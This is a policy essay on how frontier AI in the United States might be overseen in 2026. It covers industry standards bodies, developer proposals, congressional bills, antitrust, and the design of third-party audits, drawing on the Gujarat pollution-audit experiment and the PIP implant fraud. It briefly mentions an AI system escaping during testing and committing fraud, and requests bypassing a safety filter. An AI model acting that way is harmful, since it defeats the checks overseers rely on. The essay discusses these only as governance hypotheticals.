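The review may be less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in mid-2026 as proof that Washington can switch off a leading model overnight. The Cato Institute cites export controls on Anthropic's models as an example of a de facto market ban. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, told Nolan that the August framework was a "de facto licensing regime". Companies that know officials have such powers have a strong reason to volunteer,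 although no published rule specifies which result would lead officials to act.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Some developers wanted a permanent body with published standards. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. AI companies would fund the new body, the federal government would back it, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Altman, Nadella and Musk welcomed the plan.

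The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order to create it, but the plan stalled. Two articles relaying reporting by The Information give different reasons. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports*, attributes it to a lack of support within the administration. Both can be true, since the two executives' opposition may be why the order lacked support among officials. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

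OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would still follow FINRA's example, but without government oversight. FINRA has power because federal law requires most brokers to join it and a public agency supervises it. The Authority would lack that power, so an AI developer could decline to join or leave after a bad result.

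李 lists four planned functions for the Authority: supporting third-party testing before release, setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specifying how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accrediting independent auditors. The third could matter a great deal because developers' safety frameworks rely on words like "meaningful" and "significantly". A body that decided what those words require would be setting thresholds, even if it described its work as implementation.

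The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted the Authority to add tests of its own. The two bodies could then reach different results on the same model. If CAISI found that a model tripled a novice's chance of making a biological weapon and the Authority found a 1.2-fold increase, the developer could cite the lower figure, and neither body would have the power to settle the disagreement.

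The people under discussion for senior posts included Arati Prabhakar, a science adviser to President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Paul Christiano, one candidate for scientific adviser, already advised CAISI and sat on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some candidates had not yet heard from the group. In late September the companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but they had not settled its membership or enforcement powers.

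Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. The Forum funds research, publishes guidance on safety practices and helps members exchange information about threats. The Authority might accredit auditors and judge whether a particular model is fit for release, neither of which the Forum does. The Authority would also start with narrower coverage. TechCentral describes xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, whereas 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the Authority's first round of assessments.

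### What each developer has asked for

The companies behind the Authority have also proposed public regulators, and their proposals differ. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five developers.

Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which industry would fund and government would supervise. Developers would certify their own "significantly more capable" models to FARO before releasing them. Established audit firms would check each developer once a year, focusing at first on whether it had followed its own stated process. Hassabis's plan would eventually have required models to pass an outside body's tests, but under FARO the developer would make the judgement before release and the audit might come months later.

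OpenAI wants to make CAISI the government's central testing body. On the day of the June order, it called for a binding national framework, mandatory CAISI tests for the most powerful models, independent audits and whistleblower protections. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private company can replicate. The biological-weapons example supports this argument, because the developer lacked the government's intelligence about attackers.

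According to Pielemeier and colleagues, OpenAI's policy agenda does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. CAISI's size is also a difficulty. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewers of OpenAI's plan warn that a testing requirement can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. They also question the plan's reliance on a new market of private assessors, because with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. If each of the five submitted four models a year for a 30-day review, testers would have fewer than two models to review at a time on average. That number looks manageable, but it would be harder to test each model in the depth it needs.

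Anthropic has published the most direct proposal, which calls for a federal agency with explicit power to test frontier models and block any that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei has compared the agency to the Federal Aviation Administration. Anthropic's framework also suggests assigning assessors to companies at random, so that a developer cannot choose a lenient one.

A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was weaker than the public proposal. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not have needed a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company may reasonably think that a modest bill has a better chance of passing, but this power to block was substantially narrower than in the public proposal, which would have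 let an agency act on a "significant" risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Meta rejects review before release. Zuckerberg argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. He proposes that companies instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff while training continues. Officials might learn of a danger earlier, but Meta would still decide whether to release the model. Pielemeier and colleagues found that his essay doesn't mention external audits, although the accord he signed requires one.

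In 2023, Microsoft proposed that a new regulator license the most capable models and the data centres used to train them. This is the oldest of the five positions and one of the strictest, but Microsoft has not signed the accord or joined the three companies planning the Authority.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would give the decision to the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

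The oldest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors, after publishing a much longer discussion draft in June. The July version would require large developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent, government-licensed organisations. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

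Even supporters criticized the waiting period built into that power. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards earlier, not only once a catastrophe was imminent. The July version would also have replaced state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall, because it overrode so many state AI laws. Trahan's revised version would no longer override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, so the bill has lost its Republican co-author. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

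Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. If they are right, the bill would mainly replace an unpublished procedure with a public one. Like FRONTIER, it would rely on independent organisations for testing.

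The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities, and its power to require human oversight of AI research would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research.

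Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the president signed it in March 2027, its ordinary safety standards would begin in September 2028. Maloy's support makes it the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump would still have to sign any bill or Congress would have to override his veto, and he has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

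| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who writes the tests | Who verifies | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | President and companies name the dangers, and each company sets its limits | Each company and its auditor, until they agree on common standards | An auditor the company hires | The company |
| Federal review under the June order | Administration officials | Federal agencies, partly in secret | Administration officials | No one under the order itself |
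| Standards Authority (planned) | The Authority and its member companies | The Authority | Third parties, and perhaps the Authority | Undecided |
| Google's FARO | Presumably FARO, under government supervision | Not specified | The developer, with yearly checks by audit firms | The developer, unless it cannot certify |
| OpenAI's proposal | Federal government | CAISI | CAISI and independent auditors | Not specified |
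| Anthropic's proposed agency | Federal government | The agency | The agency and independent assessors | The agency, or a court under the leaked bill |
| Meta's position | Not specified | Not specified | Government sees partly trained models | The company |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Congress, without binding federal standards | Commerce regulator and independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Commerce Department |
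| MONITOR Act | Congress and the Commerce regulator | Commerce regulator and independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Commerce regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Congress and the Commerce Department | Government | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce secretary |

Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, and its developer has set the limit at a threefold increase. Under the accord, the developer can release the model if the company's controls work as intended. Under FRONTIER, a verifier would have to judge whether the company had dealt with the risk adequately, without a federal limit for comparison. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could set the limit at a 1.5-fold increase, and the model would fail regardless of the developer's limit.

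### The case for industry leadership and the case against

Industry's strongest advantage is speed. The accord's signatories must hire auditors within about three months of signing, while the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June had not received a House vote by December. The Cato Institute argues that companies can also update voluntary commitments as models change, and that letting them choose their auditors avoids the delays of government licensing. The comparison somewhat overstates industry's advantage, because the accord took so little time partly by leaving out thresholds, test methods and penalties, which are the hard parts of writing a law.

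Developers' expertise is also hard to replace while CAISI remains small, but the government can use their knowledge without letting them decide the standards. Axios quotes an argument that the government should build up its own expertise because developers have a commercial incentive to promote what their models can do, and the government needs to be able to check for itself.

Some people favour private standards because they distrust the White House more than the companies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. The Cato Institute similarly warns that the accord gives officials wide latitude to punish a company with little justification, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. These are good reasons to limit political discretion, but a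 body that three developers founded to assess their own models would need protection from its founders too. A majority of independent directors, as Hassabis proposed, would provide some protection, as would published criteria for blocking a model. Congress could also require a public agency to publish such criteria.

The most obvious objection is weak enforcement, since a company can leave a voluntary body and its competitors can decline to join. Bill Gates was among those who said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The FTC can hold a company only to promises it has made publicly, so a company that promises more takes on more legal risk, as it does under California's law.

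Smaller developers have a different complaint, that the rules may favour the companies that help write them. The Standards Authority would write the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment, and a test that costs a few million dollars would burden Google much less than a start-up. Developers of open models have more reason to worry, because they cannot withdraw a model's weights once people have downloaded them. A standard that assumes a developer can monitor every user would therefore exclude them. The Decoder makes a similar point about OpenAI's call for compulsory federal tests, which it says could favour large companies and shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Public rules could therefore also exclude some developers, but a public agency normally has to publish its proposed rules and answer objections, while a private body can choose whom to consult.

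Both Hassabis's plan and the FRONTIER Act try to limit this burden. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. The FRONTIER Act bases a developer's duties on its spending on AI research and development, according to the Office of Congressman Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Neither approach would help a well-funded developer of open models.

Critics also fear that private standards will displace law, because legislators may conclude that the problem is already being handled. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made a related point to The Information, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution without solving the problem. The sequence of events gives some support to this fear, since the White House told companies to agree among themselves before it would go further. Congress,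 however, has so far continued to propose legislation. The two strongest bills appeared two months after the accord, and the revised FRONTIER Act protects stronger state laws that its predecessor would have replaced. The midterm elections and the summer's hacking incidents may explain this better than the accord does, and voluntary standards could still weaken a bill that adopts their definitions.

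### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Companies that set standards together also risk violating American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreeing on a common way to measure danger is usually lawful, because it can help customers and leaves each company free to compete. Agreeing to delay products is much riskier, because cartels raise prices by restricting what they sell, and a joint promise to release fewer or weaker models could look like the same conduct, whatever the motive.

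If three developers agreed on one test for biological-weapons help and each chose its own limit, they would probably be fairly safe legally. An agreement not to release any model above 1.5-fold would be more useful for safety but legally riskier. The law therefore encourages industry bodies to standardise tests and leave thresholds to individual firms. The international committees and the European code produced a similar division for other reasons.

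A 2004 law limits the damages that a successful antitrust plaintiff can collect from a standards body that has notified the antitrust authorities. The law covers the body but not the participating companies, and it requires open and balanced procedures. A Standards Authority run by three developers would have difficulty qualifying unless it admitted other interested parties.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies talk about safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that includes xAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

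The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Executives who reach the same view separately and state it in public have not made one, even if each hopes the others will follow. Private discussions about pacing would be stronger evidence, and so might the standards meetings that the companies promised in the accord. Trump's signature does not by itself exempt those meetings from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, one of the country's two main antitrust enforcers, is also a vice chair of the task force overseeing the accord's implementation.

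Congress could clarify what cooperation antitrust law allows. The bipartisan CATS Act would remove antitrust barriers to sharing information about AI threats and let companies collaborate on standards and benchmarks, according to a July release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Google supports the bill. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could confirm that companies may share test results and incident reports. An agreement on when they must all stop would need firmer legal protection, or the government would have to set the limit itself.

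## Auditors and licensed private regulators

Most of the American proposals rely on a third party to check the developer's work. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that nearly 30 countries back a joint statement calling for independent evaluation of AI. More than 200 researchers and evaluators also signed a letter in September asking for standards for independent evaluators. People who agree on the need for independent checks may still disagree about what evaluators should do.

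### Testing, auditing and writing the rules

A tester examines a model, and in the biological-weapons example would measure how much the model raises a novice's chance of success. An auditor examines a company, and would check whether the developer ran the tests its safety framework promised and acted on the results. A licensed private regulator writes rules for its clients, under an authority the government can withdraw. It might decide which tests a developer must run and what score is too high.

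Testers, auditors and private regulators can reach different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model doubled a novice's chance of success at a harmful task, and its developer's framework set the limit at a threefold increase. A tester would report the doubling, while an auditor would report that the company had followed its framework. A private regulator that set its limit below a twofold increase would tell the developer not to release the model.

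The value of any of these verdicts depends on who chooses the third party, who pays it, what it may see and who reads its report. An evaluator that hopes the developer will hire it again has a reason to be lenient. Payment can create the same pressure, but it is separate from selection because a developer can pay into a common fund without choosing who receives the money. Restricted access limits what the third party can discover. A report that only the developer sees can help it fix a fault, but regulators cannot act on the findings and the public cannot use them to compare companies.

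Evaluators currently sign contracts with the companies whose systems they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember who worked on the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that this can create a conflict of interest. The science of testing is also unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

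### Two designs for private regulators

Clark and Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which government sets the required outcome and private regulators compete to supply the rules. Every company in the regulated industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. Regulators compete for clients on cost and efficiency, but they are not supposed to compete on how much safety they deliver, because each must achieve the government's required outcome to keep its licence.

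For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator could require its clients to share driving data and use machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour, while another could develop a different method. The government would measure accidents among each regulator's clients, and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients' cars crashed too often.

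Clark and Hadfield expect a market in private regulation to attract more money and engineering talent than public budgets can. It would also simplify the government's task, which might be to supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. That advantage disappears for frontier AI, which has only about five developers. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that two or three companies would struggle to support competing regulators. If each regulator needed at least two clients to stay in business, five developers could support only two.

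Ball built on this idea in 2025 but made participation voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety and security standards, certify developers that met them and audit each developer once a year. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud committed by a system that escaped during testing.

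| | Clark and Hadfield | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer take part? | Yes | No |
| Who sets the required outcome? | Government | Mainly the private body, though lawmakers could add targets later |
| Why would a developer comply? | The law requires it | Protection from misuse lawsuits |
| How does government discipline a lax regulator? | It restricts, suspends or revokes the licence | It revokes the licence, and all the regulator's clients lose their protection |

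Ball's design lets private bodies set more of the goals. The commission would judge whether an applicant was technically capable and independent, but it would not have broad power to make rules. The private body would therefore decide how much help a model may give a novice, at least until lawmakers set their own target.

Ball defends the protection from lawsuits by comparing AI to electricity and telephones, since someone defrauded over the phone cannot sue the telephone company. Ball also thinks that without the protection, judges and juries who lack technical expertise would write the first standards for AI. But an injured person would lose the right to sue the party most able to pay, and the developer would have less reason to prevent misuse beyond what its certificate required. Ball offers weaker versions that reduce these problems. The protection could stop above a set amount of damage,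 such as $500 million, or courts could presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

### When the lax regulator is cheaper

Both designs could lead regulators to attract clients by asking less of them. To counter this, Ball proposes that if one client causes a major harm and the commission finds that the regulator was negligent, the regulator loses its licence and all its clients lose their protection. Each client then has a reason to avoid a regulator known for leniency.

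Whether this works depends on the numbers. A developer saves money with the lax regulator if:

C_strict − C_lax > q × L

Here C is the yearly cost of following each regulator's rules, q is the chance that the lax regulator loses its licence that year, and L is what the developer would then lose along with its protection. Suppose the strict rules cost $60 million a year in testing and delays, the lax rules cost $10 million, and L is $400 million. The lax regulator saves the developer $50 million a year, so the developer will choose it unless q exceeds 12.5 percent.

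Suppose also that each client of the lax regulator has a 2 percent chance a year of causing a harm serious enough to expose it. With n clients, and a chance a that a government audit uncovers the problem first:

q = 1 − (0.98)ⁿ × (1 − a)

| Developers using the lax regulator | Expected loss for each, no government audits | Expected loss for each, audits that succeed 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
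| 1 | $8 million | $47 million |
| 2 | $16 million | $54 million |
| 5 | $38 million | $75 million |

Without audits, the lax regulator is the cheaper choice even if all five developers use it. With audits, a single developer still gains from choosing it, but if a second joined, the expected loss would rise above $50 million for both. Ball's shared penalty can therefore stop several developers from choosing the same lenient regulator, provided the government checks for leniency before a disaster reveals it.

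These figures are invented and depend on the government always acting on what it finds. If all five developers used the same lax regulator, officials might hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would remove the whole industry's protection at once. Clark and Hadfield would limit each regulator's market share and make it easy for developers to switch regulators, so that the threat to revoke a licence stays credible.

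The government also has to detect lax regulators, but accident counts help only where accidents are common. A city with thousands of self-driving cars would soon have enough crashes to compare two regulators. For catastrophic misuse of AI, suppose each client of a strict regulator has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a major harm, and each client of a lax regulator has a 2 percent chance. If each regulator has two clients for ten years, the strict one has an 82 percent chance of a spotless record and the lax one has a 67 percent chance. The government would probably see two clean records and learn almost nothing about which regulator was lax.

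The government would have to examine the private regulators' work. Officials could repeat a sample of each regulator's tests, which would require access to the models and staff who can run the tests. They could also require all regulators to run some common tests, so that a lenient one stood out. Clark and Hadfield add that rival regulators have a reason to report a competitor that wins clients by cheating. But if there were only two regulators, a tip from one about the other would need careful checking.

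In a voluntary scheme, it is also true that no developer will pay more for a certificate than the legal protection is worth to it. A regulator whose rules cost more than that would have no clients, even if the rules were the right ones. Compulsory participation removes this limit on what the rules can cost.

### State laws on independent verification

American states have begun to turn these designs into law under the name "independent verification organisations". The state sets safety goals and authorises private verifiers, which develop the technical criteria and assess companies that volunteer. The main promoter is the non-profit Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his scheme. Hadfield has praised the Connecticut version.

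| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | SB 384 and HB 797 | Signed by April 2026, orders a study of the idea |
| Connecticut | HB 5222 | Legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme in May 2026 |
| California | SB 813 | Signed in September 2026, creates a voluntary licence for verifiers |
| California | AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026, requires AI auditors to register |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed in July 2026, requires yearly audits of large developers from 2028 |

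The entries for Virginia (Fathom, 2026) and Connecticut (Fathom, 2026) come from Fathom's announcements. Virginia's law only requires a legislative commission to evaluate the framework, which is a much smaller step than the promotional language suggests. In Congress, the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would also use independent verifiers.

California has gone furthest in regulating the verifiers themselves. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports the signing of both laws. Neither requires companies to be audited. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, if someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This protection is much weaker than the immunity Ball proposed, so developers have less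 reason to volunteer for an audit, but a lax verifier would also do less damage.

AB 1405 governs a wider group. From January 2029, only registered auditors may assess whether a company's AI controls comply with California law. They may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, worked at the company and was responsible for what is being audited. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. Auditors register by describing their services, methods and qualifications, so a register entry is better evidence of an auditor's identity than of its quality. Only SB 813's voluntary licence requires an auditor to demonstrate expertise in AI risk.

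In both California and Illinois, a company can still choose its own auditor. Nine days after signing the California laws, Governor Newsom brought forward much of the timetable. He also asked for expert advice by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including placing verifiers inside frontier developers and having them check the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

### Polluting factories in Gujarat

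Rules against conflicts of interest do not guarantee honest reports. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court order had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution control board. The system already had safeguards. The board certified auditors every two years, no auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

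Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, then worth roughly $480. Taking all the readings properly at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all of them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system over two years. They took 473 factories in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a reform with four parts:

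- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also took repeat readings at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with real pollution in both groups.

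| Outcome | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while repeat readings showed that 59 percent did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

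Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at factories under the reformed one. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the result, because the same firms changed their behaviour when their incentives changed.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot isolate the effect of random assignment. Duflo and colleagues found separate, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also explain why the parts may depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody repeated them. If repeat readings were the only change, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

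Frontier AI differs from factory pollution in ways that weaken the comparison. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and auditors and colleges measured it with the same equipment and procedures. There is no legal limit on how much a model may help a novice, and two competent teams can reach different scores because one is better at drawing out what the model knows. A gap between a first test and its repeat would therefore be weaker evidence of dishonesty. The Gujarat board also had power over the factories, about one in ten of which had lost their water or electricity as a penalty at least once in the year before the experiment. Truthful reports probably reduced pollution because the factories expected the board to act on them.

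### The PIP breast implants

An auditor can also miss a danger that falls outside what it agreed to examine. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified that the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) met European safety rules. PIP filled its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received the implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*.

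Under those rules, a manufacturer of high-risk devices hired an approved certifier to audit its quality system and examine the product's design. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV said its job was to inspect the manufacturing process and had never included checking the implants themselves. AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018) reports that TÜV later called the fraud "undetectable". PIP did set out to deceive its certifier, and a French court sentenced its founder to four years in prison for fraud.

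PIP's purchase records could have revealed the fraud. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the company had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. TÜV's French subsidiary had said it checked the raw-material records. In 2018 France's highest civil court held that the certifiers should therefore have investigated further, and sent the case back for another hearing.

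Courts have disagreed about what a certifier owes the public. A French court found TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. According to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, the 2013 court thought the checks should have been easy because only one gel was authorised. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence of a problem. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, an appeal court in Versailles cleared TÜV's subsidiary in January 2021 because it had received no such evidence. A Paris court reached the opposite conclusion that May.

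A certifier has little reason to look for evidence if its duty begins only when evidence appears. The EU has since made surprise audits of device manufacturers compulsory.

Clark and Hadfield named another system for auditing medical devices, the Medical Device Single Audit Program, as a promising model for AI. Regulators from five countries accept one private auditor's report, and they watch some of the auditors at work. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth suggests that companies liked having one audit instead of five, but it does not measure whether their devices became safer. Watching the auditors addresses a weakness that PIP exposed. But the auditors still examine a manufacturer's quality management, so a company that falsifies its records could deceive them as PIP did.

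### Google's and Anthropic's plans for auditors

The Gujarat and PIP cases help in assessing AI companies' current proposals. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes terms for the yearly "procedural" audits of a developer's compliance with its own framework. Anthropic (2026) proposes that an outside evaluator independently assess how dangerous the developer's models are.

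| | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat reform | Google's plan | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Factory | Researchers, at random | Developer | Developer, or random assignment in some cases |
| Who pays | Factory | Central pool | Developer | Possibly government or a common fund |
| What the auditor sees | The plant, on three visits | The same | A set list of documents | Unredacted risk report, the most capable models and answers to questions |
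| Who repeats the work | Normally nobody | Engineering colleges | Not specified | Perhaps a government agency |
| Who reads the report | Factory and regulator | Factory and regulator | Developer and a supervised industry body | The public |

Under Google's plan, the developer would choose and pay the auditor, the two features that most plausibly corrupted the old system in Gujarat. The plan also limits the auditor to "predefined, standardized, and focused" sets of documents, such as the summaries that developers publish about their models. Google reasonably wants to prevent leaks of trade secrets and make audits consistent. But a list that PIP and its certifier had agreed on in advance might well have left out the silicone purchases.

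A similar fraud or error at an AI company might involve the filter that blocks dangerous requests. The developer's documents could say that the filter screens every request. An auditor who compared the number of requests the model answered last week with the number the filter processed might find that a tenth of the requests had bypassed the filter. To make this comparison, the auditor needs raw logs and the freedom to ask for them.

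Under Google's plan, a developer could also correct faults before the auditor finalised the report, which would go confidentially to the new industry body, FARO. Audits are meant to prompt quick repairs, and publishing an unfixed security hole would help attackers. But if the final report left out the corrected faults, FARO could not tell a careful company from one that relied on the auditor to find its faults every year. The report could record each fault alongside its repair. Google describes the procedural audit as a first stage, to last until FARO has standards good enough for auditors to assess the models directly.

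Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, say whether it disagreed with the main conclusions and judge whether the developer had withheld too much from the public version. The evaluator could not reveal confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish, including about how the developer behaved during the review. Pielemeier and colleagues found that, of the five companies' proposals, Anthropic's went into the most detail on keeping assessors independent.

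Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators to developers at random to prevent "evaluator shopping" for lenient assessors. Government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the highly rated ones, particularly when the stakes are high. This resembles the Gujarat reform, but Anthropic presents random assignment and common funding as options, and its basic requirement is only that each developer engage a qualified evaluator. The plan also contains no routine repeat testing, so a randomly assigned evaluator could still do a superficial job. Anthropic does want a government agency that could eventually evaluate models itself, and such an agency could repeat a sample of the evaluators' tests.

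OpenAI has said that every state law should require independent audits, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, while Microsoft would tie outside testing to a licence. A law that only requires an audit leaves the questions in the table unresolved and could permit an arrangement much like Gujarat's before the reform.

### Access to models and the supply of auditors

An evaluator needs computing power as well as permission. The evaluator METR used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI paid for the credits (Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*). Few non-profits could afford several investigations like this each year. An evaluator that relies on a company's credits depends on that company even if someone else pays its fee, though this doesn't show that METR softened its findings. To avoid this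 dependence, a common fund would have to cover computing costs, or the law would have to require developers to supply computing power without conditions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors go beyond testing the model and examine the whole organisation, including its security, how it makes safety decisions and how it uses its models internally. It proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers know what an audit can and cannot establish. The lowest level would be the baseline for frontier AI, and the next would be a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Such a scale could stop a company from presenting a review of its paperwork as proof that its model is safe.

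Few organisations can do all of this. Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, argues that the law requires little of auditors. They must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have relevant competence and share no financial interest with the developer. The law creates no licence, register or disciplinary board for them.

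Large accounting firms know how to check a company against written controls but have little experience with frontier models. Specialist evaluators understand the models, but they mostly test systems rather than certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. According to the article, such ties are incompatible with the Illinois law. An evaluator whose research involved no money might still qualify, depending on how a court interpreted "financial interest". A joint team from an accounting firm and an evaluation group could combine the two skills if both passed the independence test.

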